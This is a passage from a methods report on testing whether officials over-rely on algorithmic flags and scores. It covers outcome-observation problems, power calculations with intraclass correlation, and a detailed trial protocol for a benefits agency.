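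The results for larger disagreements are harder to interpret. Where the first model's score was exactly three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw that score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect, but it is positive, so the researchers seem to have subtracted the rates in the wrong order. Even with that corrected, there is no clear pattern, because the effects at four and five points go in both directions. But the evidence that officers are unaffected by large differences is weaker than the overall figure suggests.

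A benefits agency choosing between two equally accurate models could copy this design to find out whether the score sways decisions more for one group of claimants than another, without knowing which decisions were right. The agency would not learn whether officials catch mistakes. Lee and colleagues point out that officers could produce the same result by ignoring the score or by using it sensibly and giving little weight to small differences.

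The paper also acknowledges that its design had consequences for real people, since some applicants would have had a higher score from the other model. An ethics board had approved the study, and no score could admit or reject anyone automatically. A benefits agency would need similar review and would have to check that the law allows it to handle similar claims under different procedures during a trial.

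### When the office sees only some of the outcomes

An office may learn whether a decision was right only if it went a certain way, such as stopping a payment. Suppose officials stop 400 payments and 100 of those stops later prove wrong. After a new warning, they stop only 300, and 60 prove wrong. The error rate among stopped payments has fallen from 25% to 20%. But the officials continued 100 payments they would previously have stopped, and 60 of those were overpayments. The warning therefore prevented 40 wrongful stops but caused 60 missed overpayments, a net increase of 20 mistakes. An office that looked only at stopped payments would wrongly conclude that its officials were making fewer mistakes.

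The Peruvian researchers had this problem when they asked whether the algorithm affected the quality of enforcement. They could see fines only for completed cases, and the algorithm may have changed which cases analysts completed. They found no significant difference in fines but warn that this comparison is weaker evidence than their main result.

When a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released. Imai and colleagues deal with this through *principal stratification*, grouping people by what they would do under each possible decision. For example, some people would return to court whatever the judge decided, while others would return only under strict conditions. Because the judge makes only one decision about each person, nobody can tell for certain which group that person belongs to, so the researchers have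 to use assumptions to estimate the groups. The judge may also have known things the researchers didn't, such as what a lawyer said about someone's job or family, so they checked how much their results depended on a key assumption.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses data from the same trial to compare the judge's decisions with those the risk assessment alone would have produced, even though the judge made every decision in the trial.

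A benefits office can more easily use seeded cases and random audits that include continued payments. These methods require fewer assumptions than a statistical model of what would have happened.

### How many decisions does a test need?

The Dutch experiment with the teacher evaluations gives a realistic idea of the numbers. Citizens followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and in 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Suppose an office wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and each person makes one decision. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

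n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.123 and p₂ is 0.086. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is 7.85 × 0.1865 ÷ 0.00137, or about 1,070 people in each group. The Dutch experiment had groups of 383 and 409, so it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap this size at the 5% level.

It takes far more people to show that a fix narrows the gap. Suppose the fix halves it by reducing the 12.3% to 10.45%, while the 8.6% stays the same. The test now needs four groups, because it has to compare the two surnames both with and without the fix. The effect to be detected is the difference between a gap of 3.7 points and one of 1.85:

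n = 7.85 × 0.3587 ÷ 0.0185² ≈ 8,200 people in each group

That makes about 33,000 people in all, close to the earlier estimate of 34,000, which assumed slightly more variation. Detecting the gap itself would take only about a fifteenth as many, because the effect here is half the size, which quadruples the number needed in each group. Comparing two gaps instead of two rates roughly doubles that number again, and there are twice as many groups. If the true gap is smaller than 3.7 points, which is quite possible given how uncertain that estimate is, even 33,000 people would be too few.

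No benefits office has 33,000 reviewers, but each reviewer can decide many cases. A reviewer's decisions resemble one another, however, so 100 decisions by one reviewer provide less information than one decision by each of 100 reviewers. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance from 0 (none) to 1 (each reviewer always decides the same way). If each reviewer makes m decisions and sees the same version of the screen throughout, each reviewer's decisions provide as much information as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones.

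The table shows what this means for a fix expected to reduce the over-reliance rate from 70% to 60%, assuming ρ is 0.05.

| Decisions per official | Equivalent number of independent decisions | Officials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 353 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 51 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 34 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 21 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 18 |

The first few repeated decisions do the most to reduce the number of officials needed. Going from one decision per official to 20 cuts that number by about nine-tenths, but going from 100 to 500 cuts it by only three officials in each group. With a ρ of 0.05, one official's decisions can never provide more information than 20 independent decisions (1 ÷ 0.05), however long the trial lasts.

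The adherence gap is less affected by this, because each official can judge claims from both groups. An official who follows flags more often than her colleagues probably does so for both groups, so this cancels out when the office subtracts one group's rate from the other's. In the best case, 1,650 officials deciding 20 cases each could replace 33,000 people deciding one case each. But the gap will also vary between officials, which increases the number needed. Officials who see 20 cases with conspicuously varied names may also work out what the study is about.

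### A protocol for one benefits agency

Imagine an agency with 540 reviewers in 90 teams of six. Its model flags claims where the reported earnings don't match the tax record, and each reviewer handles about ten such claims a day. The agency wants to test two remedies:

- **New screen.** The reviewer uses the second screen from the earlier example, which shows her the payslip and asks for her own explanation before the model's flag appears.
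- **Duty to justify.** The reviewer uses the old screen, but she knows that someone outside her management line will ask her to justify a random tenth of her decisions. She doesn't know which ones.

The control group keeps the old screen and has no new duty. The new screen takes about 40 minutes a day, so the agency reduces the caseload of teams that use it. The agency also gives the second group time for its justifications. The trial therefore tests each remedy together with the extra time it requires. Giving the control group an extra 40 minutes a day would show whether the time alone makes a difference, but over eight months this would take about ten years of one person's work. The agency decides not to do this because it would have to provide the time anyway if it adopted a remedy.

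| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | Baseline measurement in all teams |
| Month 3 | Random assignment and preparation |
| Months 4–5 | First measurement with the remedies in use |
| Months 10–11 | Second measurement, six months after the start |

**Test cases.** In each measurement period, every reviewer decides 40 seeded cases, half with a wrong flag and half with a correct one. The agency writes 120 files so that no reviewer sees the same one twice. Each file has two versions that differ only in the claimant's name, and each reviewer is randomly given one of them. At six minutes each, the test cases take 6,480 hours over the trial, or nearly four years of one person's work. The agency hires temporary staff to cover this time so that real claimants don't wait longer.

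The files describe invented people. The software blocks every letter, payment change, debt and fraud marker for these cases. Before the trial begins, a technician tests the blocks by trying to trigger each of these outcomes. The cases also stay out of performance statistics and the model's training data.

Reviewers know that some cases will be tests, but not which ones. They don't learn their results until the trial ends, because immediate feedback would train the control group too. Managers never see individual results, because reviewers might otherwise concentrate on spotting the tests.

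**Random assignment.** A statistician outside the agency sorts the teams by region and baseline over-reliance rate, then randomly assigns 30 to each group. Assigning whole teams means reviewers get most of their advice from colleagues in the same group. A reviewer who moves to another team stays in her original group for the main analysis.

The agency's main measure of the remedies will be the over-reliance rate on the seeded cases in months 10 and 11. It expects a rate of 70% in the control group and wants to detect a fall to 60%. Each team decides 120 cases with wrong flags in that period. If ρ within teams is 0.05, those cases provide about as much information as 17 independent decisions. Because the agency compares two remedies with the control group, it uses a stricter 2.5% significance level for each comparison. It therefore needs 25 teams per group, and the other five allow for teams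 that merge or drop out. The agency will calculate ρ from the baseline data before it assigns the teams, and will reconsider the plan if ρ is much higher than 0.05.

**Other measures.** The under-reliance rate needs special care. If the aid is right 80% of the time, a 2.5-point rise in under-reliance would cancel out a ten-point fall in over-reliance, but this trial could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 10%. More test cases would hardly help, because decisions within a team are too similar.

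Adjusting for each team's baseline rate would help more. If the correlation between teams' baseline and later rates is 0.7, the adjustment halves the number of teams needed. Even then, the agency should report the likely range for the total number of correct decisions, and should not treat a statistically insignificant rise in under-reliance as proof that under-reliance did not rise.

The agency also compares the adherence gap between the two versions of each file, separately for wrong and correct flags. The smallest change it could detect is, at best, about seven percentage points. So it might find that a remedy halves a 20-point gap, but it would almost certainly miss the halving of a gap as small as the Dutch one. The agency also records how long each claim takes, which documents reviewers open and how many decisions claimants appeal. Auditors who can't see the flag or the claimant's name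 recheck a random sample of real decisions, including payments that reviewers continued.

**Stopping rule.** An independent committee reviews the safety data every month. It immediately suspends all test cases if one affects a real person. It stops a remedy if, compared with the control group, claimants wait an average of five working days longer or the audits give very strong evidence (p < .001) that reviewers wrongly stop more payments.

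Even if a remedy seems to be working, the committee doesn't end the trial early. The benefit might fade by month 10, and repeated checks make a false success more likely. If the agency tested a useless remedy at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, it would have about a 14% chance of declaring the remedy effective at some point.

**Preregistration.** Before it assigns the teams, the agency publishes the main measure, the sample size, the stopping rule and the analysis it will run. It also states how much worse it considers a wrongful stop than a missed overpayment, so that nobody can choose the weights afterwards to favour a remedy. The agency should explain any later changes to the plan. Ferreira and Cermeño León, for example, report that they had preregistered the number of corrections to each case as a measure of quality but couldn't obtain it.

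The agency should commit to publishing the results, whatever they are, within six months of the last measurement, and make sure that its contract with the software supplier allows this. It should report every effect with its margin of error, because two null results can mean different things. If the new screen reduced over-reliance by one point, with a margin of three points either way, other offices could conclude that it has little effect. If it reduced over-reliance by five points, with a margin of 12 points either way, they would know only that they needed a larger trial.
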